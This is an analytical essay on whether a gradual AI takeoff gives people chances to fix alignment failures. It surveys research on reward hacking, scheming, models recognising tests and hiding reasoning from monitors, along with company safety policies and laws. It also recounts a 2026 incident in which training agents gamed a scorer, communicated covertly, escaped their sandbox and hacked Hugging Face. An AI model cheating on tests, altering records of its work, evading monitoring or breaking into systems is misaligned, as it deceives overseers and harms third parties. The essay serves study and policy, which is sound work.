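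Replying to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that people have to get the critical attempt right, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. He points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures and unmet standards for understanding AI systems. They can even study in advance how an AI might try to look more aligned than it is. In his view, they must solve that problem to survive, and can then go on to the others.

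Yudkowsky's list had granted that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) restates the point with examples from space flight ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had learned a lot from earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but this wasn't enough to save the mission. NASA lost contact with the probe eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

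His other example is the Viking 1 lander, which could accept software updates by radio, so engineers could fix some faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update for its battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they could not send any more updates. People can normally retrain an AI or shut it down, but they may likewise be unable to correct it if the failure affects their ability to do either.

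Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Much of the pessimism about having to succeed on the first critical attempt therefore depends on a separate claim, that people can't learn enough from safer cases. Carlsmith also questions whether any single AI system has to reach the point where it could take over alone. If the rest of the world keeps enough power to stop each system, people may be able to learn from failures for longer, although groups of systems could still pose the same problem.

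Both sides therefore accept that researchers can learn something from experiments on weaker systems, but they disagree about how much of it will apply to stronger ones. Christiano expects a lot of it to apply, because he thinks developers will keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, with no drastic jump from weak to strong systems. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities for long, since training constantly selects for systems that do impressive things.

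But a model's motives could change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Shah told 80,000 Hours that an unexpected jump in capability was unlikely, but that a model's tendency to behave badly could change significantly between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects on it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026). If either is right, a gradual takeoff gives researchers more practice, but that practice may not resemble the critical attempt.

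### Problems that products can hide

People usually solve technical problems because their products won't work otherwise. Christiano concedes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that alignment may be different. He writes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving it, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. Researchers can still run the experiments, but companies can make money without waiting for the results.

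John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks commercial pressure also damages the science. He was responding to Shlegeris's prediction that a slow takeoff would bring a lot of industrial alignment work. Developers often train models on human ratings, and a model can earn a high rating by solving a problem or by hiding it from the rater. Wentworth argued that the most successful-looking systems will tend to be those whose training rewarded hidden problems over visible ones. The danger of an AI takeover would then never look much more obvious than it already did, even in a slow takeoff.

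Shlegeris answered that people who use these systems all the time will notice when they are slightly misaligned. He thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed, partly from using it themselves, that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in a way that people were somewhat unhappy about. He also expected small AI catastrophes to make the danger more obvious. Wentworth replied that unhappy customers give a company a reason to change the feed, but only until they stop noticing anything wrong. He added that repeatedly fixing the visible problems might even create subtler ones.

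Both seem right about the problems they have in mind. A developer will fix a chatbot that ignores instructions because it will annoy users. But a chatbot that gives convincing wrong answers to questions its users can't check may keep selling well, so someone has to look for that kind of problem deliberately.

Wentworth also argues that people probably survive where trial and error works for alignment, so researchers should mostly focus on cases where it fails. This challenges the argument for working on gradual takeoff, because it implies that the default risk is low in the worlds where learning from failures is easy. But he treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't. There may be many cases in between, where it works only if someone has built a better test or found the right cause of a failure, and extra effort could decide the outcome in those cases.

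### Experiments on misbehaviour and its repair

Researchers can create a problem deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear in a product. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in ways nobody had trained it to be. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

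Training the model on human ratings in ordinary conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations. But it continued to misbehave when it carried out multi-step tasks as an agent. This is much like what Wentworth had feared, since anyone who tested it only in conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

A less obvious fix worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a harmful AI. The researchers had therefore produced a problem in a weak system, found a plausible cause and greatly reduced the problem. But they had taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such misalignment arises unprompted, and it can't show that the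 fix would work on a much stronger model.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested a fix on a wider range of situations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

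That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but it may overstate how well the fix works. In their written reasoning, the models often identified the situation as a test of their alignment. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, they found that greater awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Awareness of this kind can also grow during training. In one OpenAI training run, the model went from recognising that it was in a test 2% of the time to 20.6%. That wouldn't hide much covert behaviour by itself. Suppose a model never takes covert actions in tests it recognises, but takes them 13% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 10.3%. For recognition alone to explain a fall from 13% to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of tests.

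The tenfold rise is more worrying than the level. A model that can reliably tell tests from real use could pass every test and still misbehave when it matters, which is the strategy Shah worries about. Testers who rely on what a model writes down may also undercount how often it recognizes a test. They can make tests more realistic and check what models do in real use, but a test of whether a model would seize power can never be entirely realistic.

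### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read it to find problems that the answer doesn't show, and sometimes to tell deliberate deception from a mistake.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model read the chain of thought of a stronger one that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The weaker model caught much more cheating this way than from the stronger model's actions alone. The researchers then penalised the stronger model for thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. With too much of this pressure, the stronger model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention, so the weaker model missed the cheating.

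A developer that wants to keep learning from a model's reasoning therefore has to resist the obvious response to what it finds, which is to train the model to have more acceptable thoughts. After such training, the model may still cheat but no longer reveal it in its reasoning. The developer can instead use the reasoning to find tasks that reward cheating and repair them.

Many people worry that monitoring the chain of thought could break down within a year or two, according to Wiblin, while Shah's median estimate in December 2025 was around four or five years. OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, became harder to monitor. This doesn't show that monitoring has become impossible, and Shah's estimate could still turn out right, but it counts against the hope that gradual progress will make failures easier to see.

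Researchers would then need other ways to look inside a model. Christiano thinks most plausible approaches to alignment offer sources of feedback besides a model's misbehavior. If an approach requires understanding how a model works internally, for instance, people can test that understanding long before they depend on it. *Deceptive alignment* means that an AI behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim. Christiano has put the chance that people can study it in advance, if it emerges as a problem at all, at more than 50%. Those odds are a good reason to do the research, but they leave a large chance that researchers get no useful practice with the most dangerous failure.

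### How quickly developers can respond

A fix also has to reach the models that companies use. Shah told Wiblin that a model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred constraints, from following instructions to speaking several languages, and that a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly affect the others. His team can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. He says implementing good ideas is now harder than finding them.

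This matters more if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a company needs six months to diagnose a failure and build the repair into its models. The repair will be ready for the next generation if a new one arrives every year. But if one arrives every two months, three will appear before the repair is ready, even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI capabilities will likely improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

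AI could speed up the diagnosis and repair too. Researchers can save time by building realistic tests and tools for tracing causes before the failures appear. But the six months also include the time a company takes to decide that the problem is worth fixing.

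## Decision points and the interventions available at each

A fix for an unsafe model helps only if someone with authority over the model acts on it. In a gradual takeoff, every generation of AI before the decisive one brings several decision points. A fast takeoff might have only one generation before the decisive one, and its developer might never release it. But decision points make extra safety work more valuable only where the work changes what the people in charge know or can do.

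### Before a large training run

When a company's leaders decide whether to start a large training run, they can't test the model yet, so they have to judge from earlier models, smaller runs and forecasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes how in August the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its own safeguards. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so it may have to decide again during a run.

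Companies try to decide in advance which abilities would require them to act, and they call these *capability thresholds*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

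OpenAI first used the Critical label in September 2026, for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, but before it was sure, it required its strictest security for work involving the model and monitored every use of the model that involved tools.

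Still, the framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds. The revision could make the rules stricter, but it shows that a company can move a threshold as its models reach it.

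Anthropic has weakened its promise more openly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but can't promise to do alone.

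Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such a case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

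Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic can still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. But a gradual takeoff probably leaves several companies close together, so the situation in which Anthropic has promised least may be the most likely one.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a leading developer of the new policy, notes that Anthropic could always revise the old version and had warned that it might do so if other companies made no similar commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. This seems right, but it also suggests that persuading one company to promise more may achieve little unless its competitors face similar obligations.

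Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed *perplexity* as the common measure that shared obligations need. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below some limit until they could monitor AI better.

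Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because developers can measure it during training. But companies use different test data, and letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and proposes requiring developers to show that they can monitor their models before passing the first threshold. OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be or who would enforce it.

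### Before internal use

Employees usually get a new model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI is less certain about a model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During internal deployment, employees give the model real work and wider access, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model behaving well.

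It also depends on monitoring. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more sophisticated AI investigators, which alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If the staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Before a worrying model finishes training, a company has to build the detectors, reserve the computing power and give the people on duty the authority to stop work.

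Companies can assemble their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing AI as well as deploying it. OpenAI has introduced safety cases into its process.

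For example, a company might claim that its model won't sabotage the training of its successor. While the model is weak, the company can argue that the model couldn't do this without someone noticing. Once that stops being true, the company has to argue that it restricts and reviews the model's work closely enough to catch sabotage, or that the model isn't inclined to attempt it. Anthropic expects a similar progression, and warns that when AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider that AI may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

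A safety case lets critics find its weakest assumption, but it doesn't improve the evidence, and the company that writes it also wants to use the model. Early safety work can produce better evidence. For example, a reliable test for sabotage would strengthen the case for one model and could be reused for the next, as long as later models couldn't recognise it.

People outside an AI company may learn about its internal use of a model too late to influence it. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The model may have been in use for a month before that analysis appears.

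### Before release

Companies have more options at release. They can hold a model back, offer it only to vetted customers, or block some of its abilities for everyone else. For example, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that stop dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

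Staged access turns one decision into several and lets each group of users supply evidence for the next decision. It works well for faults that ordinary use reveals, such as a safety filter that certain prompts can get round. It is less useful against a model that behaves well until it has more power. It also requires the developer to keep control of the *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, because a developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them.

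The evidence at this point includes tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards and sometimes an outside evaluation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that company policies typically also call for tests during training and after deployment. Repeated testing matters because users and researchers may find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

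Outside evaluation could make the evidence more trustworthy, but much depends on when it happens. Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

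Anthropic requires a full external review of a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request other reviews. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. But they receive it up to a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have decided, though it could still influence the next decision. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing reviews earlier.

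METR has also begun a broader assessment of Anthropic's models and safety practices, which the company agreed to in October 2026. Such evaluators need experienced staff, secure access and income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they assess. These take years to build, so early funding and training could make a large difference even if many more people enter the field later.

### When AI does much of the AI research

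Under Anthropic's policy, this point arrives when either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has at least doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research.

"Doubled" here means that a year brings as much progress as two years would at the earlier pace. If companies normally get three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, their effective computing power grows 9-fold in a year and 81-fold in two. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive might not double the pace, because the company could run short of something else, such as computing power for experiments.

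Thresholds for automated research are hard to apply in time. Anthropic's previous policy also had a lower one, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that lower threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. In July it clarified that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the current threshold if other factors slowed progress by about as much. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. This finding suggests that the decision point is no longer remote, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy compares the actual pace with past progress.

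The company could respond by redirecting AI labour to safety research, restricting what AI may approve, or waiting before it uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose each model has to wait a fixed number of days before it can help build its successor. If each generation depends on help from the previous one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait at most 4. If a generation would otherwise take 180 days, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% and a 90-day wait at most 50%. If automation had cut the time to 30 days, the same waits would add up to 47% and 300%. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the work in the meantime. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is fairly slow and a greater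 effect as progress speeds up.

Governments can't impose such a wait sensibly unless they know what is happening inside the companies. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, told Wiblin in October 2025 what she would ideally like companies to report:

- the highest scores that any internal model has reached on tests of hacking, software engineering and autonomy, at fixed dates such as every three months
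- the share of changes to the company's code that AI mostly wrote and AI mostly reviewed
- how much higher-level decision-making authority the company gives AI in practice
- how staff use AI, how much faster they think it makes them, and the results of any controlled experiments on this
- whether the company is observing faster progress in its research

Reporting test results on fixed dates matters because companies now publish them when they release a model. A company could use a much stronger model internally for months, and the danger might come from that model. Cotra also wants companies to report how much of their code AI writes and reviews, because development is limited by the speed of human review. If AI is doing both, that limit is disappearing and the company is trusting AI more.

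She doesn't expect test scores alone to make anyone sound the alarm, since models keep getting top scores on each test without becoming able to take over the world. Faster research is a much clearer sign, but she says it comes very late. The share of code that AI both writes and reviews may be a more useful early warning, although it would also rise if a company became careless about reviews.

Cotra thinks the time between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI could be a year or less. Suppose it is 12 months, with reports at the end of months 3, 6, 9 and 12. If a government takes six months to act on a report, only the first two would arrive in time. An agency that could act within a month could also use the third. Companies resist this kind of reporting because it could embarrass them or help competitors, but Cotra argues that small government agencies probably couldn't interpret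 the evidence fast enough alone, so the public should see it too.

### After a serious incident

The company is usually the first able to act, and it needs records of what its AI did and a way to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models on research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It could do this because people still controlled the machines and could cut off access.

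Governments respond more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned that the US Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could be transformed in that time. He explained that safety advocates had therefore focused on measures, such as transparency laws, that would give people better information or prepare for a fast reaction later.

An incident can briefly make politicians willing to act, but they need a ready proposal. Investigators need to know which records to demand, and companies need to describe incidents in comparable ways. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and reporting protocols. Researchers could prepare much of this beforehand, and it would be useful after many kinds of incident.

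### What the law can require

After Anthropic published its framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, according to GovAI, which says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So voluntary rules can matter even if companies later weaken them, because legislators may already have written parts of them into law.

| Law | When it applies | Main trigger | What developers must do | Maximum fine |
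|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Evaluate and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
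| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect such a company's decision to release a valuable model, though the duty to publish could still expose it to criticism or lawsuits.

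None of these laws requires a company to get permission before a large training run. The EU's rules apply mainly once a model is on the market. California also asks large developers for summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Californian and EU requirements, covers released models but only some risks from internal ones, such as a model evading oversight. So the law is weakest before training and during internal use, where automated AI research would begin.

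Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should check AI companies. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Both depend on having enough competent auditors who are willing to refuse approval.

Amodei wants to close the gap in the earlier stages. Under his proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, and evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do at banks. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such careful management can make the risk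 acceptable and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Another approach is to limit the computing power that developers may use. Inspectors could check this partly from outside by tracking advanced chips, monitoring large data centres and comparing a company's training records with what its chips did. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the same computing power does nine times as much after two years. Amodei prefers to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but regulators would need much better access to the models to apply them, and he has not proposed specific ones.

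### Whether more decision points mean more chances

Suppose there are five decision points, each with a 20% chance that someone adopts a measure that would be enough to prevent catastrophe. If the decisions are independent, the chance of preventing catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if the decisions all depend on the same thing, such as whether one chief executive takes the danger seriously, they succeed or fail together and the chance is still 20%.

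More decision points can mean more chances to prevent a catastrophe or more chances to cause one. If any one of five independent opportunities is enough to prevent it, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of prevention is about 67%, and a sixth opportunity raises it to 74%. If instead five independent steps must all go right, and each does so 90% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is about 59%, and a sixth step lowers it to 53%.

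Many real opportunities are partly dependent on one another. Suppose there is an even chance that political and commercial conditions allow anyone to act. If they do, each of five decision points offers a 40% chance of success, and if they don't, none does. Each chance is still 20% on average, but the probability of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%. A sixth decision point would add only 1.6 percentage points, while raising the probability of favourable conditions from 50% to 60% would add 9.2.

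One success is enough only for measures that last. If a legislature rejects a reporting law after one incident, it can pass the law after the next, and the law then applies to later models. The same is true of a permanent right of access for outside evaluators. Anything advocates prepare for one attempt remains useful for another. But the opportunities aren't fully independent, because the same companies may lobby against the law each time.

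A company's decisions about whether to pause are likely to be strongly correlated, because the same executives face the same competitors before training, before internal use and before release. If they go ahead the first time because a rival is close behind, they will probably have the same reason later. A rule that also binds the rival may do more than presenting the evidence again. Safety test results can be correlated too, since a model that recognises one test may recognise them all.

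Containing dangerous AI is closer to the case where everything has to go right. If all 12 companies with these frameworks built models capable of causing a catastrophe, and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping its models under control, there would be only a 54% chance that all 12 succeeded. They would have to succeed again with each new generation of models.

Companies use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, all three miss only one in 1,000. But a model that attempted 1,000 such actions would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past them. If it learned to defeat all three in the same way, one action in ten would get through, and the model would probably succeed within seven attempts.

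## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Warnings are of little use if the people who receive them carry on as before. Christiano has predicted how people would react to warnings about AI, and the events of 2026 are a first test of his prediction. That summer, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, and the systems' developers had to decide what to stop.

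### What Christiano predicted

Christiano is less hopeful about institutions than about research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he concedes that there may be no "fire alarm" for AI. He doubts there will be a strong consensus that catastrophically risky systems could arrive soon until such systems already pose a meaningful annual risk to human existence. He sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even with a consensus. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and COVID made him less confident.

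In December 2022 he guessed that concern would slow AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle. In his median bad case, he expected a delay of one to two years, and he thought anything longer would be politically hard. He expected warnings such as failed attempts by AI to seize power, and thought they would persuade the leading companies. He believed people resisted slowing down because existing systems posed very little risk, which was true at the time.

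Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who was debating Christiano, doubted that warnings would achieve so much. He expected people to dismiss misbehaviour in the laboratory, and a capable AI to avoid misbehaving in the real world until it thought it could win. Christiano also thought a disappointing outcome was possible, in which everyone learns of the danger but it is hard to fix or measure, so the world pauses briefly and moves on.

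### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI meant most of them to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service for downloading software. An agent that was missing a file used it to ask whether any other agent had the file. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

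OpenAI had a clearer warning on 27 June. Its technical report describes an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They found that agents taking the test were using the download service as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that someone had gained administrator access, closed the gaps it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

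By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Some searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, for help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. They then targeted OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster there by 19 July.

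Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

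OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to respond between the first signs and the start of the break-in, including two weeks after the alert of 27 June. It then took eight days to notice the break-in.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

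The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task by cheating. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they also researched how to alter their records. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

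OpenAI blames four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Before the attack, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without the protections it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

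The missing safety work was fairly mundane. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Hindsight may have influenced that estimate, and an alert might not have been enough, since staff responded to the June alert by letting the test continue. But someone who got the monitoring extended to internal tests, or wrote a clear rule about when to stop one, might have prevented the attack. The argument for working on gradual takeoff relies on opportunities like this. OpenAI has since made both changes, so the same work would now add less.

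The outside investigators could not examine the decisions that matter most here. They spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the events of 7–13 July, and had no mandate to assess the events of May or how the company investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they write that the report discloses any removals important to their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the agency that investigates American air crashes. METR itself has called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies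 would reliably address its causes.

People still disagreed about how alarming the attack was. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot we get. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both descriptions can be true. An attack by agents trying to pass a test is easier to dismiss than an attempt to seize power, even if it shows that a company can lose control of hundreds of agents for a week. This fits Christiano's view that there may be no fire alarm.

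### Other incidents

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI has also reviewed what its models did earlier and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident, and the measures OpenAI took in August had not blocked every route to the internet.

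### What the companies stopped

The two companies interrupted training several times. *Pretraining*, in the last row, is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data.

| What the company did | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
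| OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

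During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. It now bars internet access during frontier training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several more weaknesses, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had resumed because it judged its repairs good enough, and they may have been, but testers could still find weaknesses.

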